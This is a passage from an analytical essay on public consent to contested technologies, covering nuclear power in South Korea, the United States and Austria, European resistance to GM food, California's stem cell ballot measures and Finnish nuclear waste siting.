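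The public could not freely oppose any of this. Park's government jailed critics and censored newspapers, and so did the military government that followed his assassination in 1979. Korea's first commercial reactor opened in 1978, and seven were running by the time voters directly elected a president again in December 1987.

Jasanoff and Kim cite historians who think Park's regime also depended on spontaneous consent from below. Many Koreans probably shared his hope of national development, since incomes were rising fast. But sharing that hope is acceptance rather than consent, and it is hard to tell how many of the majority who stayed silent were willing.

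Koreans also had far less financial protection than Americans. In 1975, Korea's limit on total compensation for a nuclear accident was 3 billion won, or $6.2 million. The American limit was $560 million, about 90 times as much. The Korean government raised its limit to 6 billion won in 1987 and 50 billion in 2001, which was still a small fraction of the American figure.

After the Three Mile Island accident, three national newspapers ran articles on the safety of Korean plants in the first week of April 1979. But the government kept building plants, and by 1984 a state engineering company was studying a standard Korean reactor design. In 1983, when an American magazine published an article about a World Bank document on serious safety problems in Korea's nuclear programme, Korean newspapers were still under political control.

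The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, fourteen months before mass protests forced the South Korean government to concede free elections. After that, people disputed nuclear safety much more openly. In 1988 the safety of two planned reactors at Yŏnggwang was a leading issue in the National Assembly's annual audit of the government, and the science ministry invited experts from the IAEA to examine the design. After islanders on Anmyŏn protested against a plan for nuclear waste, the government set up a foundation in 1992 to calm public concern. Officials could no longer ignore objections, and they responded partly with publicity.

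The vision also continued to influence some of its critics. In the 1990s, South Korea agreed to supply reactors of its own standard design to North Korea as part of an international deal. Jasanoff and Kim report that many activists who opposed nuclear power, or sympathised with those who did, welcomed this because it might ease tension and hardship in the North. Nuclear policy later changed with elections. President Moon Jae-in adopted a plan to phase out nuclear power in 2017, and his successor dropped it in 2022.

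### What Lewis Strauss promised in 1954

The most famous American promise about nuclear power came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. In September 1954 he told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also predicted fast and safe travel over and under the sea, much longer lives, and an end to great famines.

Defenders of the industry have said that Strauss meant fusion, which joins light atoms and has not yet supplied electricity commercially, rather than fission, which splits heavy atoms and powers every existing nuclear plant. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, pointed out that Strauss strongly supported a fusion programme that was still secret, so he could not have named it. His son and former colleagues agreed that he meant fusion. If they are right, critics have for decades blamed fission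 for a promise about fusion.

The case that Strauss meant fission is much stronger. In the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, reports finding nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest he meant fusion. The staff suggestions for the speech and most of the speech itself were about fission. A few days later, reporters on *Meet the Press* asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors. He repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it. When he discussed fusion publicly in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect, stressing "very".

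It is less clear that the promise deceived anyone. Strauss said he was speaking for himself and that a serious government body should not indulge in predictions. *Electrical World*, a trade magazine, called the phrase a "delusion", and the head of a Cleveland utility called it a myth because fuel was such a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel accounts for $10 of a $50 bill, for example, free fuel still leaves the customer paying $40 for the plant, wires and staff. James Ramey, a former commissioner, said nobody had taken Strauss very seriously.

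Ramey was thinking of people in the industry. William Laurence, a Pulitzer-winning science reporter at the *New York Times*, featured the phrase prominently in articles and a book, and wrote that nuclear fuel would become extremely cheap within a decade. His readers had no particular reason to know how much of their bill paid for fuel. No poll from the 1950s seems to show how many of them believed it.

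### American opinion before and after the accident

In their 1989 article *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced how American media explained nuclear power from 1945 to the late 1980s. They sorted coverage from television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns into "packages", each built around a central idea, or frame, of what the issue is about. One package presented nuclear power as progress. Others presented it as a technology running out of control, a question of whether companies and officials were accountable to the public, or a bad investment.

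In the first two decades, the media presented nuclear power almost entirely as progress. In October 1966, fuel partly melted in the experimental reactor on Lake Erie that trade unions had tried to stop ten years earlier, and the national media paid little attention. By the time of the more serious accident at Three Mile Island, the press had other ways of interpreting nuclear power. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, runaway technology and public accountability became the main interpretations, and *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare".

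Gamson and Modigliani treated media coverage and public opinion as parallel systems, each with its own way of interpreting events, and did not claim that one simply drives the other. They argued that coverage helps to explain why support was already falling before the accident, why it recovered somewhat when publicity declined, and why more people favoured nuclear power in general than a plant in their own community. This is plausible, but editors also respond to what their audience already thinks, and editors and audiences were both responding to the same events.

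CBS News, often with the *New York Times*, has asked Americans over several decades whether they approve of building more nuclear power plants. Gallup asks whether they favour nuclear energy as one source of the country's electricity. Because the questions differ, the two series can't be combined, but each shows how opinion changed.

| Year | Pollster | Timing | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | CBS News | Before Three Mile Island | 69% |
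| 1979 | CBS News | Just after Three Mile Island | 46% |
| 1986 | CBS News | Just after Chernobyl | 34% |
| 2008 | CBS News | No recent accident | 57% |
| 2011 | CBS News | Just after Fukushima | 43% |
| 2010 | Gallup | Before Fukushima | 62% |
| 2016 | Gallup | Five years after Fukushima | 44% |
| 2025 | Gallup | No recent accident | 61% |

Three Mile Island can't account for the entire 23-point fall in support between 1977 and 1979, since some of it came before the accident. But support also dropped after Chernobyl and Fukushima, so it is hard to doubt that accidents matter. Brookings (2016) describes Three Mile Island as a watershed that convinced many Americans that the technology was too complex for its operators. If so, many of them or their children later came to a different view, since support in 2008 was 23 points higher than after Chernobyl.

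Gallup's series reached its low point in 2016, with no new accident to explain it. Fuel was cheap that year, so people may have seen less need for nuclear power. The Pew Research Center found a similar recovery since then, with support for more nuclear plants rising from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. Concern about climate change, concern about energy supply, and the passing of time probably all contributed to the recovery, but the polls don't show how much each mattered.

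### What ended the reactor orders

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975, two in 1978 and then none for decades. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Orders had therefore nearly stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, even though 69% of Americans approved of building more plants in 1977.

Most of this early collapse had economic causes. Before 1973, electricity use grew by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. After the oil crisis, growth fell to around 3%, which doubles demand in about 23 years, so utilities had far more plants on order than they needed. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE* also lists financing problems and competition from coal. By 1983, utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45% of the nuclear capacity they had ordered, after spending about $10 billion on the scrapped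 projects.

Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island. Many of the reactors in the other 60% were already in financial difficulty, and a utility that cancelled a reactor in 1981 may have done so because its demand forecasts went wrong in 1975.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take the opposite view in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, arguing that the accident turned the public against nuclear energy and halted the growth of the reactor fleet. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide and 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from a goal of 1,000 American reactors by 2000. But if 100 units were about 45% of the capacity ordered, utilities had ordered only a little over 220 reactors of average size, and they had almost stopped ordering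 before the accident. It is therefore hard to blame the accident for the absence of the other reactors in that goal.

The accident did more harm to plants that were still under construction. New safety rules led to redesigns and delays, and each extra year added interest on the utility's loans. Lanouette lists two plants that counted as successes in the mid-1980s: Shoreham in New York, which had taken 12 years and $4.2 billion, and Diablo Canyon in California, at 17 years and $5.6 billion. Shoreham never went into commercial service. After Three Mile Island, federal rules required an emergency plan for the surrounding area, which gave the local county something close to a veto. The county decided that no evacuation of Long Island could work and refused to take part.

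Cost was therefore the main reason orders stopped, and the accident helped keep them from returning. Public opposition also raised some of the costs through lawsuits and stricter rules, so the two causes are hard to separate completely. The unmet promise that mattered most was probably the one manufacturers made to utilities in the 1960s, rather than Strauss's. They said reactors would compete with coal, and utilities that believed them lost a great deal of money.

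More recent experience supports the emphasis on cost. In 2012, when approval was back above 50%, the NRC licensed two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate. A project in South Carolina had the same type of licence and the same design, and its owners abandoned it in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

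### Whether imaginaries explain the difference

Jasanoff and Kim write that the American and South Korean visions of nuclear power "have underwritten very different responses" to accidents and protest. A sceptic might say that they inferred each vision from the policy that prevailed, taking American regulation as evidence of a vision of containment and South Korean construction as evidence of a vision of development. If the United States had kept building reactors, a historian could have quoted Eisenhower on the world's power-starved areas and Strauss on abundance, and concluded that the American vision was "atoms for development".

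Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, finds similar circular reasoning in the idea that a vision becomes an imaginary through communal adoption. Carrigan suspects that "communal" only labels a vision that has already spread, and so can't explain why it spread. Carrigan also complains that a vision seems to lose its internal disagreements once it counts as an imaginary. The AEC of the 1950s illustrates the problem, since it included both people who promoted cheap power and people who wrote alarming accident studies.

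In *Renewing the Future*, Jasanoff and Simmet (2021) reply that such critics mistake the purpose of the concept, which is to help interpret how people came to find one future desirable and stopped considering others. Jasanoff and Simmet object to researchers who treat an imaginary as an independent variable that "drops ready-made into history" and causes a policy. If anything, they write, imaginaries are "dependent", because people assemble them from older memories, images and practices.

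This answers the charge of circularity but limits what the concept can explain. If an imaginary describes how a society came to see nuclear power, it can't also be the reason that Korea kept building reactors after Chernobyl. Hendriks and colleagues still credit the concept with explaining how and why particular outcomes gain traction, and the word "underwritten" suggests something similar. Readers should probably accept only the weaker claim, that officials in the two countries justified reactors in different terms. The comparison supports that claim but leaves open how much the terms mattered.

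Another objection is about whose visions the method records. *Energy ideals, visions, narratives, and rhetoric* (Tidwell and Tidwell, 2018) argues that research on imaginaries has relied on experts' categories, through official documents or public meetings whose agenda the experts had set. It proposes studying how citizens talk about energy in daily life, with methods borrowed from linguistics and the study of dialects. The BSLS reviewer, Matthew Paskins, makes a related complaint that the book mentions the Rwandan schoolchildren's skit but says nothing more about its content, which might have shown what the children, or their teachers, expected from computers.

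Jasanoff and Simmet answer that the 2009 paper was meant to ask how "everyday people" come to accept a national vision. That was a good question, but it can't be answered from speeches and white papers, and Jasanoff and Kim put mass media and popular culture beyond the paper's scope. Their dispute with Gamson and Modigliani shows the difficulty. The two sociologists had found that American media seldom used the image of the mushroom cloud in a ten-year period that included Three Mile Island. Jasanoff and Kim call this misleading because an image search in the 2000s returned about 40,800 examples, and they add that people may connect bombs and reactors subconsciously. But search results from decades later are little evidence of what viewers saw in 1979, and to show a subconscious link that leaves no trace in the media, researchers would need evidence from the viewers themselves. Later work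 has done better on this point. The study of Buan, for instance, used the accounts of residents on both sides of the dispute there.

Even with better evidence of what people thought, two countries are too few to isolate the effect of a vision. South Korea had little fuel of its own, a state-controlled utility and, until 1987, a government that could suppress protest. The United States had abundant coal, private utilities that had to borrow from wary investors, and courts and elections that opponents could use. The accident also happened in the United States, in Pennsylvania. Any of these differences could help explain why one country kept building and the other stopped.

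France, which had scarce fuel and a state-owned utility, kept building reactors under elected governments after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. So a country did not need a dictatorship to continue. South Korea's programme also kept growing after 1987, under governments that voters could remove. Democracy changed how officials treated objections. A vision of national development may have helped the programme survive that change, but seven working reactors and a shortage of other fuel would have helped too.

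## Genetically modified food: promises that did not persuade

A shopper who knows what is in a food can refuse it much more easily than a town can refuse a nuclear reactor. Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants or microbes whose genes scientists have directly changed, often by adding a gene from another species. The companies behind it promised crops that would feed a growing population, need fewer pesticides and provide better nutrition. Europeans had heard these promises by the late 1990s, but GM food still largely disappeared from their shops.

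The first major GM crops mostly helped farmers. Monsanto, an American chemical and seed company, sold a soybean that survives the company's own weedkiller, which makes weeding easier. For shoppers, biscuits made with this soybean were much the same as before, including in price.

In 2000, scientists in Switzerland and Germany announced Golden Rice, which contains beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of this vitamin blinds and kills children in poor countries, and *Time* suggested on its cover that the rice could save a million of them a year. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to do much good, and a version with up to 23 times as much followed in 2005. The Philippines approved it for farming in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. Golden Rice came too late to influence the European dispute of the 1990s, and it offered no direct benefit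 to well-fed Europeans.

### Monsanto's advertisements in Britain

In June 1998, Monsanto launched a £1 million advertising campaign in the British press. One advert told readers that worrying about future hunger would not feed anyone, but food biotechnology would. Others invited debate. Reuters Events quotes a headline that called food biotechnology "a matter of opinions", and the company told readers how to contact its critics. Monbiot (1998), in *Counter Spun*, called this "a masterpiece of Machiavellian subterfuge". Britain's advertising regulator rejected nine of 14 complaints about the campaign. One complaint it upheld was about Monsanto's claim of 20 years of safety testing, when the company had evidence for only 16, according to a company statement reposted by IATP, an American farm policy group.

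Monsanto paid an American firm, Greenberg Research, to track British opinion, and someone leaked the results to Greenpeace. BioWorld reports that the share of people who found GM food unacceptable rose from 38% in October 1997 to 51% in September 1998, after Monsanto's adverts had run. A source in the food trade told Beddall, a journalist at *The Grocer*, that the campaign had "backfired in spectacular fashion".

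The leaked figures are only weak evidence of that, because opinion was already getting worse. The share of people with a negative view of the term "genetic modification" rose from 36% in October 1997 to 44% in May 1998, just before the campaign, and to 50% in September. That is about 1.1 percentage points a month before the adverts and 1.5 afterward. Other news that summer could also have affected opinion. Prince Charles published an attack on GM food in June, and in August the scientist Arpad Pusztai announced that GM potatoes had harmed rats, which his data did not show.

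The campaign may even have worked on the people it targeted. According to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*, Monsanto wanted to win over the "upper socio-economic segment" of British society. Greenberg found growing support among members of parliament, civil servants and the socio-economic elite, although Monsanto was presumably also lobbying many of them. Spread across the general public, £1 million came to less than 2p per person. Some people at Monsanto knew this would not turn opinion around, according to The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe*.

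### The American information programme

Seven biotechnology companies spent much more in North America, where they hoped to reach the public before their opponents did. In April 2000 they launched the Council for Biotechnology Information. *Biotech rivals team up in effort to sell altered food* (Lambrecht, 2000) reported a budget of $50 million a year for three to five years. That is about 16 cents a year for each American and Canadian, roughly six times what Monsanto had spent per person in Britain. The first television advert linked GM crops to medicine, which people already liked, by showing a boy who could survive a childhood disease and a cotton crop that could resist pests.

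Holmes (2001), in a public relations trade publication, called the results "tremendous". On public opinion, it reported only that awareness had risen by January 2001 and that support was "holding steady". Steady support might count as a success, since Croasdale (1999) had reported that American acceptance was slipping. In autumn 2000, food companies also had to recall taco shells containing a GM maize that regulators had not approved for people to eat. But Holmes gave no percentages and described no comparison group.

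Before the programme began, Americans already liked GM food more than Europeans did. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) analysed a 1999 survey in which 69% of Americans agreed that GM foods were useful, compared with 46% of Europeans. The council's spending therefore can't explain the difference between the two continents.

### What leaflets did to shoppers

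In June and July 1999, researchers tested several ways of promoting GM food on 1,405 shoppers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe* (Scholderer, 2004) gives the fullest account of the method. Interviewers approached people in shopping centres and asked them three questions about gene technology in food. They turned away anyone who gave the most hostile answer to all three, so the sample left out the people a leaflet was least likely to persuade.

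Each shopper then compared four beers or four yoghurts, one of which was labelled as GM. The GM beer was cheap and took less energy to brew. The GM yoghurt was smooth and fat-free without additives. About 50 people in each country saw only the products. The rest also read either a four-page brochure with arguments for and against the technology, or one page about the GM product and its advantages. The researchers attributed the text to the European Commission, an invented industry association or an invented consumer association.

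*Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl, 2003) reported that the information had little effect on attitudes, whichever text people read, but made them less likely to choose the GM product. This analysis added groups in Denmark and Germany who had seen ordinary adverts, which brought the total to 1,650 people. About 20% of those who had read nothing ranked the GM product first, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Among those who had read a leaflet or seen an advert, only 13% to 15% did.

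The researchers think the texts reminded people of opinions they already had, and that people then chose accordingly. Scholderer also describes an experiment in which 400 Germans said what they were thinking as they followed news reports about gene technology. The more favourable the report, the more objections they raised.

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on nuclear power, gas and food preservatives, in which a few sentences of praise made people see slightly less risk. *Communicating about the risks and benefits of genetically modified foods*, a 2000 working paper by Frewer, Scholderer and colleagues, suggests that its findings probably apply only where people already have established attitudes. That can't be the whole explanation, since many people had firm views on nuclear power too. Praise may also have had the same small effect in both cases. On the seven-point scale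 used for GM food, the effect would have been about a third of a point, which could easily have gone undetected with a control group of about 200 people.

### Whether trust comes first

Frewer and colleagues concluded that people's trust in a source of information about GM food depended mostly on what they already thought of the food. Shoppers who disliked GM food became suspicious of whoever had apparently sent them a leaflet about it. Officials and companies often assume the reverse, that people will accept a technology if someone they trust vouches for it.

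The effect was small. Within each country, people's earlier attitudes explained 3% to 8% of the variation in how expert and trustworthy they considered the source, and the source's identity explained 2% to 5%. Attitudes explained clearly more of the variation than the source did in Denmark, but not in Italy.

Using invented associations probably also biased the result. Shoppers had no history with them, and so had little to judge them by except a leaflet they agreed or disagreed with. Trust in a real food agency, built up or lost over decades, might affect attitudes much more. The experiment is better evidence that a respectable name on a leaflet does little to win over people who already dislike the product.

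### The missing benefit

Gaskell and colleagues argue that experts misunderstood the opposition. Experts considered the benefits obvious, so they assumed the public was exaggerating the risks. But in group discussions in ten European countries, people asked why anyone needed to modify food when it was already wholesome and plentiful.

To test this idea, Gaskell and colleagues used the 1999 survey of 17 European countries. They sorted respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed risks to future generations.

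| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Would encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit and no risk | 14% | 81% |
| Benefit and risk | 18% | 52% |
| No benefit and no risk | 6% | 27% |
| No benefit and risk | 62% | 17% |

Among people who saw a risk, those who also saw a benefit were 35 points more likely to encourage GM food (52% against 17%). Seeing a risk made less difference, lowering support by 29 points among people who saw a benefit and by 10 points among people who didn't. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that many people who see no benefit don't weigh up the risks, because they have no reason to do so for something they don't want.

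The table leaves out people who were neutral or didn't know, so the 62% is not a share of all Europeans. Most of the people who rejected GM food also believed it was risky, so the table doesn't show that they were unworried. The survey also can't establish which belief came first. Someone who dislikes GM food because it seems unnatural may deny that it has any benefits for the same reason, as the affect heuristic would predict.

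A comparison with other worrying technologies is more convincing. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports a 2003 survey of 1,363 people in Britain. More of them were concerned about genetic testing for inherited diseases (59%) than about GM food (51%), but 59% called genetic testing a good thing, compared with only 14% for GM food. About as many were concerned about radiation from mobile phones (52%) as about GM food, yet people in Britain kept buying phones. People seem quite willing to tolerate a worrying technology if they benefit from it.

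But medical tests and phones have advantages besides being useful. A patient can usually decline a test, and hears about it from a doctor rather than a seed company. Medical promise doesn't always persuade people either. *Biotech remains unloved by the more informed* (Bucchi and Neresini, 2002) found that about 60% of Italians considered embryo research unacceptable.

The British survey also complicates the argument about benefits, because only 13% supported GM food while 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries. Many Britons therefore thought the industry's most ambitious promise could come true but still did not support the food. They may have wanted some benefit for themselves, since 34% thought GM food offered them none. The 56% figure may also overstate acceptance of the promise, because it is easy to agree with a hopeful statement when an interviewer reads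 it out.

### Mad cows, soybeans and pickets

British support for GM food fell from 31% in December 1996 to 22% in June 1998. The food was no less useful than before, so the lack of a benefit can't explain the fall.

Part of the reason was probably bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that infected cattle had probably given people a fatal brain disease. Greenberg told Monsanto that the public had not recovered its faith in the food safety system. In Greenberg's focus groups, telling people that British agencies had approved a seed reduced support for it. But BSE can't be the whole explanation for Europe. Austria found its first infected cattle in 2001, four years after 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against gene technology.

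People also resented having no choice. In November 1996, American soybeans arrived in European ports with Monsanto's unlabelled GM variety mixed in. One British retailer later complained to Greenberg that the public had been told, "Here it is, lump it." Shoppers had been much calmer earlier that year, when two supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes for about 10% below the usual price. According to Scholderer, the purée's market share rose quickly but fell once the promotion ended.

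Organised opposition had its greatest effect on retailers. On 1 September 1998, when labelling rules took effect in Germany, Nestlé relaunched its Butterfinger chocolate bar there as a labelled GM food. Greenpeace immediately began picketing the supermarkets that sold it. Within a week, most European chains had said they would not sell GM food until its safety was assured and customers clearly wanted it. In June 1999, five governments called for a halt to new approvals, and the European Union approved no more GM foods until May 2004.

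Greenpeace could succeed without persuading most shoppers that GM food was dangerous, because it only had to convince retailers that selling it was more trouble than it was worth. Convincing them was easy when so few customers were asking for GM food. The lack of a benefit to shoppers therefore probably best explains why GM food had so few defenders, while BSE, the unlabelled soybeans and the protests better explain why the controversy started when it did.

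### GM Nation?

In 2003, the British government held a public debate, GM Nation?, before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. It cost £500,000 and included at least 400 meetings in six weeks. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, reproduces part of the official results in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). In the 36,557 questionnaires returned, 54% of respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in the United Kingdom, and only 8% were happy to eat GM food.

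Anyone could take part, so the debate attracted people who already cared about the subject. The Ipsos survey began just as the debate ended and used a representative sample. It found that 36% opposed GM food and 39% neither supported nor opposed it.

The organisers had expected this problem and recruited ten separate discussion groups, leaving out people who knew a lot about GM crops or were involved in the controversy. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes how the groups met twice, two weeks apart, and learned about the subject in between. Most members had no fixed position. They didn't want GM crops grown soon either, but they preferred a delay to a permanent ban and were more willing to accept that there might be benefits. By the second meeting they had become more convinced of the medical benefits, but also more worried about the risks, especially to long-term health.

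The organisers concluded that people's attitudes harden as they learn more. Ten small groups are weak evidence for this, particularly without similar groups that learned nothing in the meantime. In the 1999 European survey, people who knew more biology were somewhat less likely to see only risks. But Bucchi and Neresini found that 49% of better-informed Italians considered it useless to transfer genes into fruit or vegetables. Learning more doesn't seem to make people reliably more supportive or more opposed, which counts against the view of some promoters that opponents just need the facts.

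A parliamentary committee called the GM public debate "an opportunity missed". It blamed the government for an "absurdly tight deadline" and complained that the scientific and economic reviews had come out too late to inform anyone, according to TSO's *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003). Many participants suspected that ministers had already decided. The official report, quoted in FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), described their fear that the debate was "only a camouflage".

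The government had said in advance that the debate would not be a referendum, so the participants' opposition did not bind it. In March 2004 it approved one GM maize, with conditions, but the manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the crop within weeks as uneconomic. The supermarkets' refusal to stock GM food had far more effect than the participants' opposition.

### Gene-edited crops and labels

Governments have since begun to relax the rules for gene-edited crops, in which scientists usually alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. Promoters again promise fewer pesticides, along with crops that can survive drought. England's new rules took effect in November 2025. The next month, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to treat many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones. Plants designed to tolerate weedkillers would stay under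 the stricter GM rules.

It is hard to say whether the public agrees with this. In a Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48% thought GM foods were unsafe to eat and 13% thought they were safe. Gene editing has caused much less protest, but that may be because many people don't know about it. In a 2019 EU survey, only about a fifth of respondents had heard of it.

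The EU agreement requires companies to label gene-edited seed, so farmers will be able to avoid it. Companies don't have to label food made from plants in the more lightly regulated category. Shoppers who want to avoid these plants will have to buy organic food, because the agreement bars organic farmers from using them.

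## When the public was asked: referendums, ballots and siting agreements

British ministers could set aside the result of GM Nation? because they had never agreed to follow it. Austrians in 1978, Californians in 2004 and 2020, and communities near several proposed nuclear waste sites had more power, because they could stop a project or send it elsewhere by refusing. Their decisions therefore come closer to consent than a poll can, at least where people understood the risks.

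### Austria's finished reactor

In the 1960s Austria's two main parties agreed to build nuclear power stations, expecting cheap electricity, growth and jobs. Few people objected. Construction of the first, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, began in the early 1970s. The company in charge made a promotional film, quoted in the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, that promised an uninterrupted power supply and protection from extortion by oil producers. The narrator told viewers they now knew so much about the subject that "nobody can frighten you with radiation".

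*Performing a Nuclear Power Plant That Never Was One* (Tauscher, 2024) describes a 1975 poll in which more than half of Austrian respondents considered nuclear plants more dangerous than other power stations. A majority would accept the danger if the alternative was to go without the electricity. So the promise of plentiful energy had not hidden the danger from most people, though the poll doesn't show how large they thought it was.

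In autumn 1976 the government began a series of public meetings where experts presented the arguments for and against nuclear power. Officials assumed that critics simply lacked knowledge. *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, Bayer's history of the controversy, found that almost everyone who came was already an opponent. They challenged the experts loudly, and the national media reported it. The movement used the meetings to recruit, and the campaign helped publicise the risks in a way the government had not intended.

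Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, wanted the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for opening the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant. When it refused, he called a referendum that polls suggested he would win comfortably. On 5 November 1978, with the reactor ready to run, 1,576,839 people voted to open the plant and 1,606,308 voted against, according to the plant's *The year 1978*. The plant would have opened if 14,735 opponents had switched sides. Turnout was 64%, so about 32% of eligible voters blocked the opening.

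The result seems to reflect more than opinion on nuclear power. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (Pelinka, 1983) describes the campaign as indirectly a contest between government and opposition. Bayer gives more weight to the People's Party supporters who favoured nuclear power but stayed at home because their party had not asked them to vote yes. The risk probably mattered too, since support was lower closer to nuclear sites, Austrian or foreign. In Vorarlberg, where about 20,000 people had demonstrated against a planned Swiss plant just over the border, 84.4% voted no.

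Kreisky stayed in office, and in December parliament unanimously banned nuclear power generation. Both main parties accepted that only another referendum could reverse the decision. By 1985 several polls had found a majority in favour of opening the plant, and the Social Democrats proposed a second vote. Their motion won by 91 to 90 but needed a two-thirds majority, so the ban stayed in place even though the public had apparently changed its mind. The Chernobyl accident ended the debate a year later, and in 1999 Austria put the ban into its constitution.

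Many Austrians now remember their country's 1978 rejection of nuclear power as far-sighted. *Analyzing the Social and the Technoscientific in the same Move* (Felt, 2016) asks how Austrians came to believe that rejecting nuclear power and GM crops makes their country special. In an earlier chapter, summarised by Tauscher, Felt studied public workshops on nanotechnology, where participants often referred to these two refusals. They described Austria as a small country that could choose differently from its powerful neighbours, and its public as having shown more foresight than its politicians and scientists. Felt calls this an "imaginary of the absent", a shared vision built around technologies that Austria has kept out, and argues that people must keep repeating it for it to last. The Fukushima accident gave them an occasion to do so.

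The workshops are good evidence of how Austrians use the memory of 1978, but they can't show why people voted as they did. The identity seems to have formed mostly after the refusal. Bayer and Felt's *Embracing the “atomic future” in post-World War II Austria* (2019) found that nuclear optimism had been part of how Austrians reimagined their nation after the war. Bayer argues that party politicians, who turned against Zwentendorf within days of learning how bad Chernobyl was, did more than the protest movement to create today's consensus.

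### California's vote for cures

In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. Patient advocates and scientists responded with Proposition 71, a measure on California's November 2004 ballot that would let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research.

The campaign said that nearly half of the state's families could benefit from the resulting treatments, according to a *San Francisco Chronicle* article reposted by the California Center for Jobs and the Economy. A study commissioned by the campaign found that life-changing therapies could emerge within a few years, and the campaign claimed that the state might get back more than seven times its investment. In an advert quoted by the Independent Institute, a think tank hostile to the measure, the paralysed actor Christopher Reeve said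 that stem cells had "already cured paralysis in animals".

Voters had good information about the cost of Proposition 71. The official voter guide estimated it at about $6 billion over thirty years, including interest, and printed arguments against the measure. But nobody knew how likely a cure was. The measure passed with 59% of the vote.

The measure created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) to distribute the money. The *Chronicle* found that by about 2018 CIRM's grants had produced no federally approved therapy. Most had paid for basic research, training and laboratories. Two blood cancer drugs that CIRM lists among its successes, glasdegib and fedratinib, won approval in 2018 and 2019, but both are conventional medicines rather than stem cell transplants. CIRM also helped fund a gene therapy for children born without a working immune system. In 2021 doctors in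 Los Angeles and London reported that it had worked in 48 of 50 children. However, the disease is very rare, and the therapy used the children's own blood stem cells rather than the embryonic cells that had prompted the campaign.

Scientific American's *Billions of Dollars for Stem Cell Research Institute On California’s November Ballot* quotes a CIRM spokesman who admitted that the initial promises were "a little optimistic". In KFF Health News' *Despite Failed Promises, Stem Cell Advocates Again Want Taxpayers To Pony Up*, Marcy Darnovsky, whose group had opposed Proposition 71, called CIRM a "flop" by the standard of the campaign's promises. CIRM's record looks much better by the standard of ordinary medical research, in which a treatment often takes more than a decade to reach patients, but the campaign had promised voters more than that.

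In 2020 supporters returned with Proposition 14, which would let the state borrow another $5.5 billion. The measure's title still included "Treatments, and Cures" (CIRM, *Proposition 14*, 2020). *CIRM May Be on the Verge of Winning*, from Darnovsky's group, the Center for Genetics and Society, says the campaign claimed CIRM was involved in 90 clinical trials when CIRM itself counted 64. It also criticizes the claim that the measure would cost each person about as much as a bottle of aspirin a year. The cost claim was roughly right. KFF Health News reported that the state's Legislative Analyst estimated the total cost at $7.8 billion over about thirty years. That comes to $260 million a year, or less than $7 for each of about 39.5 million Californians.

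Proposition 14 passed with 51.09%, about eight points less than its 2004 predecessor. Disappointment with the missing cures may explain some of the fall, but the pandemic had also damaged the state's finances, and President Obama had relaxed the federal restrictions in 2009, removing the original reason for California to act alone. The two results aren't enough to separate these causes. Still, a majority voted to pay again after sixteen years in which anyone could compare the promises with the results. Some of these voters may have given better-informed consent than in 2004, because they knew how slow the research had been and still wanted it. Others may never have heard about the results. According to Ballotpedia's *California Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*, the ballot summary was written at a reading level of about 16 years of schooling.

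### The local veto in Finland and Sweden

Some countries let a town refuse spent nuclear fuel because accepting it means taking on a hazard that will outlast any government, whereas taxpayers risk only money when a research programme disappoints.

In Finland, a municipality can veto a nuclear facility before the national government and parliament decide on it. Posiva, a company owned by the nuclear power producers, studied four sites in detail for a permanent repository. All four were geologically suitable, according to PNNL, an American government laboratory, so Posiva could choose between them based on local acceptance and economics. It chose Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, where two reactors were already running. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Stepwise decision making* (2020), the council agreed in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7, and parliament ratified the decision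 on 18 May 2001.

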